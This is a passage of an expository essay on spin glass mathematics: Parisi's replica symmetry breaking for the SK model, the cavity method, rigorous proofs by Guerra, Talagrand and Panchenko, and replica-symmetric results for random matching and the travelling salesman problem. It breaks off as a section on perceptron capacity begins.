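Sending the number of copies to zero does something odd to the groups. Each copy has $n-1$ partners, and $m-1$ of them are in its own group. The fraction $(m-1)/(n-1)$ tends to $1-m$ as $n\to0$. A fraction has to lie between 0 and 1, so $m$, which began as a whole number no larger than $n$, must end up between 0 and 1 as well. In 1983 Parisi worked out what this means physically. If you draw two configurations from the Gibbs distribution for the same disorder, they have overlap $q_1$ with probability $1-m$ and overlap $q_0$ with probability $m$. (In zero field, where reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, $q$ stands for the size of the overlap without its sign.)

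With equal groups, $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ also tends to 1 as $n$ goes to 0, as it should. This is because every copy has the same number of partners at each overlap, so any sum over pairs is proportional to $n$ and vanishes in the limit. Bray and Moore's two groups had failed this test.

For the SK model in zero field, with $q_0=0$ and $q_1=q$, the calculation of the previous section now gives

$$\Phi_1=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\big[(1-q)^2-mq^2\big]+\frac1m\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)^m\big]$$

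for $\log Z$ per spin. Letting $m$ go to 0 recovers the RS formula, and $m=1$ gives the annealed one. The prescription is to minimise over both $q$ and $m$.

Near zero temperature the best $m$ is proportional to $T$. Writing $m=\mu T$ and letting $T$ go to zero, the ground-state energy per spin comes to

$$-\Big[\frac{\mu}{4}+\frac1\mu\log\big(2G(\mu)\big)\Big],$$

where $G(\mu)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $\mu$. As $\mu\to0$ this is the old value of −0.798. The bracket is smallest at $\mu\approx0.82$, where the energy is −0.769. The relation between entropy and single-valley susceptibility, $-\chi^2/4$, still holds, and the zero-temperature entropy rises from −0.159 to −0.032. That is still impossible, but it is much less wrong.

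With more steps, the list of overlaps and group sizes becomes a function $x(q)$, the probability that two configurations have overlap at most $q$. The unknown is now a whole probability distribution, where Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had a single number. Parisi's formula for $\log Z$ per spin is

$$\min_x\Big\{\log2+f(0,h)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1q\,x(q)\,dq\Big\}.$$

To compute $f$, start from $f(1,y)=\log\cosh y$ and work down to $q=0$. Across a stretch from $q$ up to $q'$ on which $x$ has the constant value $m$,

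$$f(q,y)=\frac1m\log\mathbb{E}_z\exp\big[m\,f(q',\,y+\beta z\sqrt{q'-q})\big].$$

Each level of grouping contributes one such average.

The resulting ground-state energy is −0.763168 ± 0.000002 in a numerical evaluation quoted by Montanari, about one standard error from Kobe's extrapolation from exactly solved samples. The negative entropy also disappears. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, proved that the largest overlap $q_{\max}$ satisfies $1-q_{\max}<2T^2$. The single-valley susceptibility $\chi=(1-q_{\max})/T$ is therefore below $2T$, and the entropy $-\chi^2/4$ goes to zero as $T$ does. In the RS solution, $1-q$ shrank only in proportion to $T$, which left $\chi$ at 0.8.

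Nested groups also restrict the overlaps among three configurations. Two of the three must separate from the remaining one at the same level of the hierarchy, so the two smallest overlaps are equal. Overlaps of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 can occur together, but 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 cannot. This property, called ultrametricity, also holds for distances on a family tree, though nothing in the definition of the SK model suggests a tree.

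### A model that can be solved by counting

Bernard Derrida's random energy model, from 1980, offers a check on all this because one can solve it without replicas. It has $2^N$ configurations whose energies are independent Gaussians with variance $N/2$, the same variance as in the SK model at large $N$. The expected number of configurations with energy per spin near $-\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$e^{N(\log2-\varepsilon^2)}.$$

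For $N=100$ this expected number is about $10^{19}$ at $\varepsilon=0.5$, about 200 at $\varepsilon=0.8$ and about $10^{-5}$ at $\varepsilon=0.9$. Since the energies are independent, the actual number is close to the expected number when the expected number is large, and is usually zero when it is tiny. So the lowest energy per spin in a large sample is $-\sqrt{\log2}\approx-0.833$.

At inverse temperature $\beta$ the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the $\varepsilon$ that maximises $\log2-\varepsilon^2+\beta\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon=\beta/2$. The entropy per spin at this $\varepsilon$ is $\log2-\beta^2/4$, and this entropy reaches zero at $\beta=2\sqrt{\log2}$, or $T_c\approx0.601$. Below $T_c$ there are no lower levels to move to, so the energy per spin stays at −0.833 and $\log Z$ per spin is $0.833\beta$.

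The annealed average misses this and gives $\log2+\beta^2/4$ at every temperature. At $T=0.4$ that is 2.256, with an energy of −1.25 and an entropy of −0.869, whereas the true value of $\log Z$ per spin is 2.081. A sample with $N=100$ has on average $2\times10^{-38}$ configurations at energy −1.25, but these configurations still dominate the average of $Z$ because each has a Boltzmann factor of $e^{312}$.

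Now try 1RSB. Suppose that the copies in a group all sit in the same configuration and that different groups sit in unrelated ones. There are $2^{Nn/m}$ ways to choose configurations for the $n/m$ groups, and each group contributes an average factor of $e^{Nm^2\beta^2/4}$. Dividing the logarithm by $nN$ gives

$$\Phi(m)=\frac{\log2}{m}+\frac{m\beta^2}{4}.$$

At $m=1$ this is the annealed answer. The minimum is at $m=T/T_c$, which is 0.666 for $T=0.4$, and the value of $\Phi$ there is 2.081, exactly the result from counting. Two independent draws give the same configuration with probability $1-m$, which is about one in three at this temperature. Above $T_c$ the minimum would need $m>1$, which is not allowed, so $m$ stays at 1 and the annealed answer is correct.

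So the replica method, which uses fractional groups and a minimum in place of a maximum, reproduces a result that can be derived without them. But the model is too simple to test the full hierarchy. Two configurations that differ in a single spin have unrelated energies, so an overlap can only be "same" or "different". In the SK model, similar configurations have similar energies, and intermediate overlaps matter. Derrida later placed the configurations on a tree so that neighbouring branches share part of their energy. Chatterjee describes these models as a laboratory where one could compute the free energy and the weights of the states explicitly, although the tree is part of their definition and does not emerge from the model.

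### Adding one spin

In 1986 Marc Mézard, Parisi and Miguel Virasoro rederived the SK results by the cavity method. Take a system of $N$ spins and add one more, $s_0$, with new couplings $J_{0j}$. It feels the field $\sum_jJ_{0j}s_j$. Assume that the old spins are in a single state, a cluster of configurations within which any two spins are almost uncorrelated. The field is then a sum of many nearly independent terms and has a Gaussian distribution with variance $1-q$. That spread affects $s_0=+1$ and $s_0=-1$ equally and cancels. Only the mean of the field influences the average direction $a_0$ of the new spin:

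$$a_0=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_jJ_{0j}\,a_{j\setminus0}\Big).$$

Here $a_{j\setminus0}$ is the average direction of spin $j$ before the new spin arrived, which is where the cavity comes in. The old averages cannot depend on the new couplings, so over the disorder the sum is Gaussian with variance $q$. The new spin should be typical of the others, which means $\mathbb{E}[a_0^2]=q$, and out comes

$$q=\mathbb{E}_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h),$$

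the replica-symmetric equation, without any replicas.

In a real sample one observes the averages $a_j$ with every spin present. The new spin pulls each neighbour slightly towards itself, by $\beta(1-a_j^2)J_{0j}a_0$. Subtracting that pull and using $\sum_jJ_{0j}^2(1-a_j^2)\approx1-q$ gives

$$a_0=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_jJ_{0j}a_j-\beta^2(1-q)\,a_0\Big).$$

This equation is the basis of the replica-free solution that Anderson, Thouless and Palmer submitted in 1976. Its last term is the reaction term. Naive mean-field theory leaves this term out, and so treats the new spin's own influence, reflected back by its neighbours, as an outside field. The error is negligible in an ordinary ferromagnet, where each coupling is of order $1/N$ and the squared couplings add up to almost zero, but not in the SK model, where they add up to 1.

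Naive theory, which omits the reaction term, overestimates the freezing temperature by a factor of two. Where the spins begin to freeze in zero field, all the averages are small and $\tanh x\approx x$. The largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is 2, so without the reaction term a nonzero solution first appears when $2\beta=1$, or $T=2$. With the reaction term the condition is $2\beta=1+\beta^2$, whose only solution is $\beta=1$, which gives the correct temperature, $T=1$.

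A single state is not enough below $T=1$. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro therefore allowed many, and assumed that the number of states whose log-weight exceeds $w$ falls off as $e^{-mw}$. The lowest levels of the random energy model follow the same law. Adding a spin shifts each state's log-weight by a random amount $\delta=\log(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)$. If you shift every member of such an exponential population independently, you get the same population back, moved as a whole by

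$$\frac1m\log\mathbb{E}[e^{m\delta}].$$

This is the last term of $\Phi_1$. The remaining terms come from the spread of the field within each state and from the slight weakening of the old couplings when $N$ becomes $N+1$. Adding further levels of grouping also requires assuming that the states form an ultrametric tree.

### Two derivations with the same assumptions

The agreement was strong confirmation of only part of the calculation. Because the replica method takes a limit of zero copies and the cavity method uses no copies, their agreement made it very unlikely that the extension from whole $n$, or the exchange of limits, had introduced an error into the Parisi solution.

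The agreement between the two methods gave much less support to the hierarchy. *Simplified Parisi Ansatz III* (Franchini, 2026) describes the 1986 argument as deriving Parisi's recursion from the ultrametric organisation of the states and the exponential statistics of their free energies. The replica solution already had both features. If the real states had been organised some other way, the two methods could have agreed on a wrong answer.

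The two methods had already agreed on a wrong result in the simpler replica-symmetric (RS) case. The single-state cavity calculation gives the same free energy as the RS replica calculation at every temperature, and therefore the same negative entropy. "All pairs of copies are equivalent" and "there is one state with weak correlations" are the same assumption in different words, so they fail at the same temperature. Better evidence came from checks that didn't rely on this assumption, such as the simulated ground states and the requirement that entropy not be negative.

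A derivation can reach a known formula and still be wrong, as a recent example shows. Franchini (2026), in *Constructive Cavity Method*, obtained Parisi's functional by assuming that the SK state is a product of independent random energy models, which is not ultrametric. The final expression was correct, but it was known in advance, so reaching it could not reveal the mistake. *Simplified Parisi Ansatz III* later withdrew the identification as erroneous and replaced the steps that had depended on it.

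### A bound from each side

A proof had to replace the limits and the guessed matrix with inequalities. Guerra, in *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model*, published in 2003, supplied half of it. Montanari and Sen work through the simplest case, in zero field. Take a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1, multiply the SK couplings by $\sqrt t$, and give each spin an independent random field of variance $q(1-t)$. At $t=1$ this is the SK model. At $t=0$ the spins do not interact, and $\log Z$ per spin is $\mathbb{E}_z\log(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ and integrating by parts over the Gaussian disorder gives a derivative of

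$$\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[(1-q)^2-\mathbb{E}\langle(R-q)^2\rangle_t\Big],$$

where $R$ is the overlap of two configurations of the mixed model. Integrating from 0 to 1,

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z=\Phi_{\rm RS}(q)-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\langle(R-q)^2\rangle_t\,dt.$$

A square cannot be negative, so $\Phi_{\rm RS}(q)$ is an upper bound for every $q$ and every $N$. This also explains the strange rule about minimising, because the best upper bound is the lowest one. The identity also gives the exact error of the RS formula, which is the amount by which the overlap fluctuates around $q$ along the interpolation.

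For the full scheme, Guerra used one random field per level of the hierarchy and averaged over them with the powers $m$ of Parisi's recursion. The error is again a sum of squared deviations of the overlap, and its coefficients are never negative because $x(q)$ never decreases. Parisi's expression is therefore an upper bound on $\log Z$ per spin for any choice of $x$, so the 1RSB energy above, −0.769, is a lower bound on the average ground-state energy at every size. Guerra points out that the argument uses neither the replica trick nor the cavity method. It also makes no assumption about states. Guerra took the expression itself from the physics, and it is hard to see how anyone would have chosen those random fields without it.

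The other half required showing that the deviations vanish when $x$ is the minimiser. Guerra thought existing techniques were "far from being able to give a complete rigorous proof". Michel Talagrand gave one in 2006. He applied a bound of Guerra's type to two configurations at once, forced them to have a chosen overlap, and showed that along the interpolation any overlap other than the predicted ones carries a free-energy penalty. This proved Parisi's value for the free energy at every temperature and field, 27 years after he proposed it. Talagrand did not need ultrametricity or a decomposition into states, so his proof left open whether either was correct.

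Dmitry Panchenko proved that the tree structure, known as ultrametricity, follows from the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities. These identities describe what happens when you draw $k$ configurations and then one more. Given the overlaps among the first $k$, the new configuration's overlap with configuration 1 is a fresh draw from the overall distribution with probability $1/k$. Otherwise it equals one of the $k-1$ overlaps between configuration 1 and the others, each with probability $1/k$. Panchenko (2008), in *A connection between the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities and ultrametricity*, showed that the identities imply ultrametricity if the overlap takes finitely many values. Panchenko (2011), in *The Parisi ultrametricity conjecture*, published in a journal in 2013, removed that condition. The proof uses no replicas in the physicists' sense and no formula for the free energy.

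Mathematicians have proved the identities for the SK model only on average over slight changes to its parameters. These changes are too small to affect the limiting free energy, but the theorem strictly concerns the perturbed model.

The proof of ultrametricity also completed the rigorous version of the cavity argument. Michael Aizenman, Robert Sims and Shannon Starr had turned the step from $N$ to $N+1$ spins into a rigorous bound on the free energy, but evaluating the bound required knowing how the overlaps were arranged. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro had assumed in 1986 that the arrangement was ultrametric. Once this was proved, Panchenko could use the cavity calculation to prove the half of Parisi's formula that Guerra had left open, and he extended the result to models that Talagrand's proof did not cover.

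### How many levels

None of this determined how many levels the tree has. One or two levels would satisfy both the formula and ultrametricity, as they do in some other models. Parisi had predicted that the SK model has a continuous range of overlaps, which is known as full RSB. By 2020 mathematicians knew that the number of overlap values is infinite at zero temperature, and Yuxin Zhou later proved the full prediction just below $T=1$.

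*Full Replica Symmetry Breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (Lopatto, 2026) proves that in zero field, at every temperature below 1, the possible overlaps fill an interval from 0 to some $q_{\max}$. They have a smooth density, except that $q_{\max}$ itself has positive probability. The difficulty was ruling out gaps. The proof uses a function $\Gamma$ that satisfies $\Gamma(q)=q$ and has slope at most 1 at every overlap that occurs. If overlaps $a$ and $b$ occur but none between them do, $\Gamma$ rises by exactly $b-a$ across the gap, so its average slope there is 1. But Lopatto proved that inside a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so it is greatest at the ends, where it is at most 1. The average slope must then be less than 1, a contradiction.

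The physicists Andrea Crisanti and Tommaso Rizzo had estimated that the probability below the top lump tends to 0.548 ± 0.005 as the temperature goes to zero. Lopatto later proved that it is under 0.586, which is consistent with their estimate.

Two companion results cover the remaining cases. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, 2026) shows that in a magnetic field the overlaps again fill an interval wherever replica symmetry fails, now with a lump of probability at each end and more than 3/8 of the total in the upper one. Large language models ran the numerical experiments used to find the inequalities the proof needed. Chen's paper, whose proof ChatGPT 5.6 generated, shows that at zero temperature, for every overlap from 0 up to 1, there are pairs of configurations with that overlap whose energies per spin are arbitrarily close to the lowest.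 A Lean check of its main theorems assumes seven known analytic results. All three papers start from the proved Parisi formula and study its minimiser, so their question comes from the physics, but their proofs don't use replicas.

Parisi's prediction for the SK model is right about both the free energy and the structure of overlaps, although confirming the latter took 47 years.

### Real space

Real spin glasses have three dimensions, and whether RSB describes them is unsettled. Edwards and Anderson proposed the standard model, which has spins on a cubic lattice and random couplings between nearest neighbours only. The main rival to RSB, the droplet theory, holds that this model has only two states at low temperature, much as an ordinary magnet does, and that reversing every spin turns one into the other. To move from one state towards the other, the system must reverse a connected region,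 or droplet, and the energy required grows with the size of the region. Under this theory, two configurations drawn at random therefore almost always have the same overlap, up to sign, and the states do not form a tree as they do in RSB.

*On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (Chilin, Marinari and colleagues, 2026) describes two further possibilities between these. The four pictures differ in how much energy it takes to reverse about half the spins, and in whether the surface of the reversed region is so convoluted that it passes through a fixed fraction of all the links in the lattice.

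| Picture | Cost as the system grows | Surface of the reversed region |
|---|---|---|
| RSB | stays bounded | fills space |
| Droplet | grows without limit | does not fill space |
| Chaotic pairs | grows without limit | fills space |
| Trivial–non-trivial (TNT) | stays bounded | does not fill space |

Chilin and colleagues simulated lattices of up to 18 spins on a side at about a fifth of the freezing temperature. The number of links that the surface crosses grows as a power of the lattice's side, and the power is 3 if the surface fills space. Earlier work on lattices of up to 8 spins on a side put the power at 2.58. The new simulations agree with that estimate on lattices that small, but the power rises as the lattice grows. Chilin and colleagues take 3 as the simplest reading, which favours RSB. But they extrapolate from sizes that span barely more than a factor of two, and the estimate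 has already changed once with lattice size.

Bernaschi, Fernández and colleagues (2026) got a more precise result in *Low energy excitations in a long prism geometry* by simulating long bars of spins and measuring how the distance over which spins stay correlated along the bar grows with its width. Mean-field theory predicts that this distance grows as the width to the power 4/3, while the droplet theory predicts a power of 1.24 ± 0.01. They found 1.35 ± 0.03, more than three standard errors from the droplet value. The widest bars were 24 spins across, and fits that use only the wider ones give 1.39, which is further from the droplet prediction but also agrees less well with 4/3. Parisi is an author of both this study and the previous one. That is no reason to discount the measurements, but it would be good for supporters of the droplet theory to repeat them.

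Evidence from magnetic fields fits RSB less well. Mean-field theory predicts a transition in a field, at the AT line, whereas droplet theory predicts none. Vedula, Moore and Sharma (2024), in *Evidence that the AT transition disappears below six dimensions*, used a one-dimensional chain with long-range couplings as a stand-in for lattices of different dimension, which allowed them to simulate up to 65,536 spins. As the effective dimension fell from 10 to about 6.5, the field at the transition shrank, extrapolating to zero at six. They concluded that Parisi's scheme does not suit three-dimensional spin glasses, but acknowledged that finite-size corrections are largest just where the line is supposed to vanish.

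Aguilar-Janita, Martin-Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of de Almeida–Thouless line below six dimensions*, directly simulated five-dimensional lattices of at most 10 spins on a side and did find a transition in a field. They cite earlier simulations that also found one in four dimensions. But similar work in three dimensions was inconclusive, and they suggest that the transition may disappear between four and three dimensions. If so, the AT prediction would fail for real materials even on the reading of the evidence most favourable to RSB.

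Simulators also disagree about zero field. *Chaos picture of spin glasses* (2026) also finds compelling numerical evidence for many states, but it relies on strong evidence that the surfaces do not fill space in three and four dimensions, which contradicts the result of Chilin and colleagues.

Theorems have so far only narrowed the possibilities. In *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses* (November 2026), Newman and Stein proved that, in any dimension, changing a single coupling in the infinite lattice cannot affect the stability of a fixed fraction of all the other links in a ground state. If it could, there would have to be more than one pair of ground states. This rules out one way of showing that many ground states exist, but there could still be many for some other reason, and nobody has proved how many a three-dimensional spin glass has.

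## Random matching, where the simple calculation was right

Physicists assumed replica symmetry (RS) throughout their calculation for the random assignment problem and got the correct answer, whereas they had to abandon it to get the SK model right. The problem has $n$ workers and $n$ jobs, with an independent random cost for each pairing, say uniform between 0 and 1. The aim is to give every worker a different job at the lowest total cost. Each worker's cheapest job costs about $1/n$, so the total would be about 1 if those jobs were all different. The hard part is calculating how much is added when workers share the same cheapest job.

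In *Replicas and optimization*, Mézard and Parisi (1985) predicted that the total tends to $\pi^2/6\approx1.645$ as $n$ grows. They treated the cost as an energy, computed the free energy with replicas and let the temperature go to zero. The SK calculation has one overlap for each pair of copies. The matching calculation, as Parisi and Ratiéville set it out in *On the finite size corrections to some random matching problems*, has a separate number for every non-empty subset of the copies, and RS means that this number depends only on the subset's size. The solution fitted numerical results for the minimum cost and for the distribution of individual costs within the best assignment. Before the exact solution, mathematicians could prove only that the limit lay between 1.51 and 1.94, according to the history in Mordant (2026), *A central limit theorem for the random assignment problem*.

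### The cost of one more worker

The cavity method gives the same number with less algebra. Multiplying every cost by $n$ makes a worker's lowest costs $\xi_1<\xi_2<\dots$ spaced 1 apart on average, and for large $n$ they form a Poisson process. The average scaled cost per worker then equals the original total.

Let $X$ be the minimum cost with a given worker present, minus the minimum cost without that worker. To make both costs meaningful, suppose that anyone without a partner incurs a large fixed penalty. $X$ can be negative, because removing a worker may leave a cheap job unfilled. If the worker takes job $j$, we pay $\xi_j$ but no longer have to fill that job in some other way. This saves $X_j$, the same difference computed for job $j$ in the worker's absence. The best choice gives

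$$X=\min_j\,(\xi_j-X_j).$$

The cavity assumption is that the $X_j$ are independent and distributed like $X$. Write $H(y)$ for the probability that $X>y$, which requires that no option has $\xi_j-X_j\le y$. For a Poisson process that probability is

$$H(y)=\exp\Big(-\int_{-y}^{\infty}H(u)\,du\Big).$$

Differentiating shows that $X$ has density $H(y)H(-y)$, which is the same at $y$ and $-y$. So $H(-y)=1-H(y)$, the density is $H(1-H)$, and the solution is $H(y)=1/(1+e^{y})$. This is the logistic distribution, with mean 0 and variance $\pi^2/3$.

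A pairing of scaled cost $x$ belongs to the best assignment if $x<X+X'$, where $X$ and $X'$ are the costs of accommodating the worker and the job separately. Since a worker's options occur at rate 1, the density of the cost that a worker actually incurs is $P(X+X'>x)$, and its mean is

$$\int_0^\infty x\,P(X+X'>x)\,dx=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}(X+X')^2=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}X=\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The first equality uses the symmetry of $X+X'$. By the same symmetry, even a pairing with almost zero cost has only a one-in-two chance of being in the best assignment.

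### An infinite tree in place of replicas

David Aldous showed in 1992 that the limit exists. *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (Aldous 2000, published in a journal in 2001) proved that it is $\pi^2/6$. Instead of replicas, Aldous used an infinite tree in which every vertex has infinitely many children and the costs of the edges to them form a Poisson process of rate 1. If you start from one worker in a large problem and follow only low-cost pairings, you will hardly ever return to someone you have already met, so the neighbourhood looks like the top of this tree.

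Pairing the root of the tree with its lowest-cost child, then working downwards and pairing each remaining vertex with its own lowest-cost child, gives an average cost of 1, well below $\pi^2/6$. But this rule depends on which vertex is the root, and a real assignment has no root. Aldous therefore allowed only matchings whose rule is the same from any starting vertex. He attached logistic variables to the edges so that they satisfied the equation for $X$, selected the edges with $x<X+X'$, and showed that every other allowed matching has a higher cost. The hardest step, which he had already completed in 1992, was turning a matching on the tree into a real assignment at almost the same cost.

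His theorem also confirmed Mézard and Parisi's distribution of individual costs and proved other researchers' conjecture that a worker gets their $k$-th cheapest job with probability $2^{-k}$.

This settled the zero-temperature problem, but the replica prediction covered positive temperatures as well. Shkrob (2026), in *Free energy of the bipartite random assignment problem*, proved the RS formula at every temperature in November 2026. The proof replaces $X$ with a positive variable $\mathcal H$ satisfying

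$$\mathcal H=\Big(\sum_j e^{-\lambda\xi_j}\mathcal H_j\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. Putting $\mathcal H=e^{\lambda X}$ and letting $\lambda$ grow recovers the minimum. The RS prediction for this model is therefore right over its whole range, unlike the one for the SK model.

### Exact answers for small problems

In 1998 Parisi, in *A Conjecture on random bipartite matching*, proposed an exact formula for every $n$. If the costs are exponential with mean 1 instead of uniform, the average minimum is

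$$\mathbb{E}\,C_n=\sum_{k=1}^n\frac1{k^2}.$$

Only the density of costs near zero affects the limit, so the two versions share it, and the infinite sum is indeed $\pi^2/6$. For $n=1$ the formula gives 1, the mean of a single cost. For $n=2$ there are two possible assignments. They have no pairing in common, so their totals are independent, and each exceeds $t$ with probability $(1+t)e^{-t}$. The average of the smaller one is

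$$\int_0^\infty(1+t)^2e^{-2t}\,dt=\frac12+\frac12+\frac14=\frac54,$$

as the formula requires. For $n=3$ the six assignments share pairings and this shortcut fails. The predicted value is $49/36\approx1.361$, which agrees with the complete distribution that Wästlund (2026), in *Moment generating functions in combinatorial optimization*, derives for this case. Parisi tried to falsify the formula by simulating about $10^8$ random matrices for $n=3$, 4 and 5, and found agreement to within $5\times10^{-5}$.

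He also remarked that in these cases the average of $C_n^2$ was close to the average of $C_n$ plus 1. The exact values show how convincing that looks:

| $n$ | Mean of $C_n$ | Mean of $C_n^2$ | Mean of $C_n$, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.3611 | 2.3596 | 2.3611 |
| Limit | 1.6449 | 2.7058 | 2.6449 |

The second pattern is a coincidence, although it is exact for $n=1$ and 2 and off by less than one part in a thousand at $n=3$. In the limit $C_n$ no longer fluctuates, so the mean of its square is $(\pi^2/6)^2$, and Aldous points out that $\pi^2/6$ happens to be close to the solution of $z^2=z+1$. Small cases alone would have supported both patterns. The sum of $1/k^2$ had further support because its limit matched the one the replica calculation had predicted 13 years earlier.

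The conjecture soon exposed a mistake in an earlier physics calculation. In *On the solution of the random link matching problems*, Mézard and Parisi (1987) had calculated the first correction for finite $n$ with uniform costs as $-(\pi^2/12+2\zeta(3))/n$, or about $-3.23/n$, where $\zeta(3)\approx1.202$ is the sum of $1/k^3$. Switching to exponential costs adds $2\zeta(3)/n$, which leaves about $-0.82/n$, but the correction in Parisi's sum is $-1/n$. Parisi and Ratiéville repeated the calculation, still assuming RS, and found an error in one contribution. The corrected coefficient for uniform costs is $-(1+2\zeta(3))\approx-3.40$, which is consistent with the conjecture.

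Simulations at the time had seemed to support the wrong value, and it is easy to see how. At $n=100$ the two corrections differ by less than 0.002. The variance of the minimum cost is about $1.77/n$, so single samples scatter by about 0.13, and it takes more than 5,000 of them to bring the standard error down to the size of the discrepancy. (Wästlund had proved this variance for exponential costs. In August 2026 Mordant proved, with help from AI models, that for uniform costs the fluctuations are Gaussian with the same variance.)

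An early attempt to prove the conjecture, *Exact solution of the random bipartite matching model*, did not convince Aldous, who called its argument incomplete. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund then proved it in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*, and Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma proved it independently at the same time. Both groups established a more general formula, due to Don Coppersmith and Gregory Sorkin, for the cheapest $k$ pairings among $m$ workers and $n$ jobs:

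$$\sum_{i+j<k}\frac{1}{(m-i)(n-j)}.$$

For $k=m=n=2$ this is $\frac14+\frac12+\frac12=\frac54$ again. The extra parameters allow a proof by induction from smaller cases. Letting $n$ grow in the result gives another proof of the $\pi^2/6$ limit, without replicas or an infinite tree.

### The travelling salesman

A travelling salesman has to visit $n$ cities and return to the start by the shortest route. In the random version, the distances between cities are independent, again uniform between 0 and 1, and need not correspond to any map. Mézard and Parisi (1986), in *A replica analysis of the travelling salesman problem*, found an RS solution but had to extrapolate from high temperatures to get a tour length of 2.08 ± 0.03. The cavity method gave a more precise value. Each city now needs two links instead of one, so the equation for $X$ uses the second-smallest value of $\xi_j-X_j$ instead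 of the smallest. Werner Krauth and Mézard solved it numerically and obtained about 2.0416.

Percus and Martin (1998), in *The stochastic traveling salesman problem*, compared this value with an estimate from other researchers' simulations, 2.0418 ± 0.0004 in the same units. They also ran their own simulations with distances distributed like those between nearby points in a plane. For that case the cavity prediction was 0.7251 and the simulated value was 0.7243 ± 0.0004. The gap is two standard errors but only 0.1 per cent, far smaller than the RS error for the SK ground state.

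Wästlund proved the limit for uniform distances in a paper published in 2010, by a method unlike the physicists'. A second proof, in Wästlund (2009), *Replica Symmetry and Combinatorial Optimization*, is closer to the cavity argument and covers other distance distributions, including the planar one. It starts from the shortest way to give every city two links, which may produce several separate loops. A theorem of Alan Frieze shows that joining these loops into one tour adds negligible length. Parisi and Wästlund (2018), in *Mean field matching and TSP in pseudo-dimension 1*, later showed that the cavity equation for uniform distances has only one solution, which gives the proved value.

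Efficient algorithms solve any assignment problem exactly, but no such algorithm is known for the travelling salesman problem. The replica-symmetric (RS) calculation is correct for both, so its success does not depend on the problem being easy in the worst case.

### Why distant choices stop mattering

The equation for $X$ describes each worker in terms of nearby jobs, each of those jobs in terms of other workers, and so on outwards. RS can be correct only if the starting values chosen very far away do not affect the answer.

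Wästlund turns this into a game. Alice and Bob take turns extending a path through the graph without revisiting a vertex, and whoever moves pays the other the cost of the edge. Instead of moving, a player can end the game by paying the penalty for one unmatched vertex. With best play, Bob's winnings equal the cavity quantity $X$ at the starting vertex. Suppose the players look only $k$ moves ahead and guess the value of the position they reach. RS amounts to the condition that the difference between the game's value under the guess most favourable to Alice and its value under the guess most favourable to Bob goes to zero as $k$ grows.

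A small calculation shows this happening. The penalty is 1 in scaled units, and every vertex $k$ steps away is given the largest possible value, which is also 1. For $k=1$, 2, 3 and 4, the probability that $X$ is positive is then 0.368, 0.793, 0.539 and 0.698. These results alternate below and above the true value, 0.639, and get closer each time.

Wästlund proves by contradiction that they must converge. Suppose there were two consistent ways to value every position, one favouring Alice and the other Bob, and each player trusted the favourable one. They could never agree on an outcome, so neither would ever stop. By Bob's valuation, Alice's mistakes could add up to only a limited amount, so from some point on her moves would all be nearly optimal. But at each of her moves there is some minimum chance of reaching a position where stopping is best, and Wästlund shows that nearly optimal play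 therefore cannot continue for ever. The argument needs a finite penalty, so he lets $n$ go to infinity first and raises the penalty afterwards.

The SK model behaves differently because a spin responds to all the others at once. In the cavity equation for a new spin, small independent shifts in its neighbours' averages shift the new spin's average by an amount whose mean square is $\alpha$ times theirs, where $\alpha$ is the quantity in the de Almeida–Thouless (AT) condition. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1, disturbances grow as they spread. In matching, a small enough change in $X_j$ has no effect unless $j$ is the worker's best option, in which case it passes on at its original size and follows a single chain until the chain stops.

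The near-optimal solutions differ accordingly. Aldous proved that changing the jobs of a fixed fraction of workers in the best assignment raises the cost by an amount that does not vanish as $n$ grows. The number of near-optimal assignments still grows exponentially with $n$, at a rate given by Shkrob, but as the permitted extra cost shrinks, they all come to match the best assignment on nearly every worker. In the SK model, by contrast, near-optimal configurations can have zero overlap.

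### What people could check before the proofs

Some of this could be checked in the 1980s. Mézard and Parisi showed in 1987 that their solution passed the stability test that the SK solution had failed, which was encouraging but not conclusive. The shortage of short loops was also easy to verify, because two near neighbours of a city are near neighbours of each other with probability only about $1/n$, as Percus and Martin explain. But random satisfiability problems also have few short loops, and Wästlund notes that they lack the replica symmetry of matching.

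The simulations ruled out an error as large as the SK model's, but they could not distinguish an exact formula from one that was wrong in the fifth digit. The exact cases for small $n$ were a sharper test, but they tested the limit only indirectly, through a conjecture about all $n$.

The decay of influence was harder to judge. Anyone could have iterated the cavity equation from two extreme starting points, as in the calculation above, but a check at one penalty is weak evidence about larger ones. Aldous did not need the decay for his proof and left the question open, writing that there were reasons to suspect distant influence does not vanish. Two years later, Antar Bandyopadhyay proved that it does vanish.

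## How much a perceptron can store and learn

Replica symmetry (RS) holds for random matching at every temperature. For the perceptron, the simplest learning machine, RS gives the right capacity if the weights can take any value but an impossible one if they can only be +1 or −1. A perceptron multiplies each of its $N$ inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total. Suppose it has to learn $\alpha N$ patterns, each with $N$ random inputs and a random required output, + or −. Because the outputs are random, there is no rule to discover and the perceptron can only memorise them.

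Physicists had already calculated how many patterns particular learning rules could store. Elizabeth Gardner asked instead, in papers of 1987 and 1988, what fraction of all weight vectors gets every pattern right. As long as that fraction is positive, some learning rule could succeed. The capacity is the value of $\alpha$ at which the fraction reaches zero and no rule can succeed.

### Continuous weights

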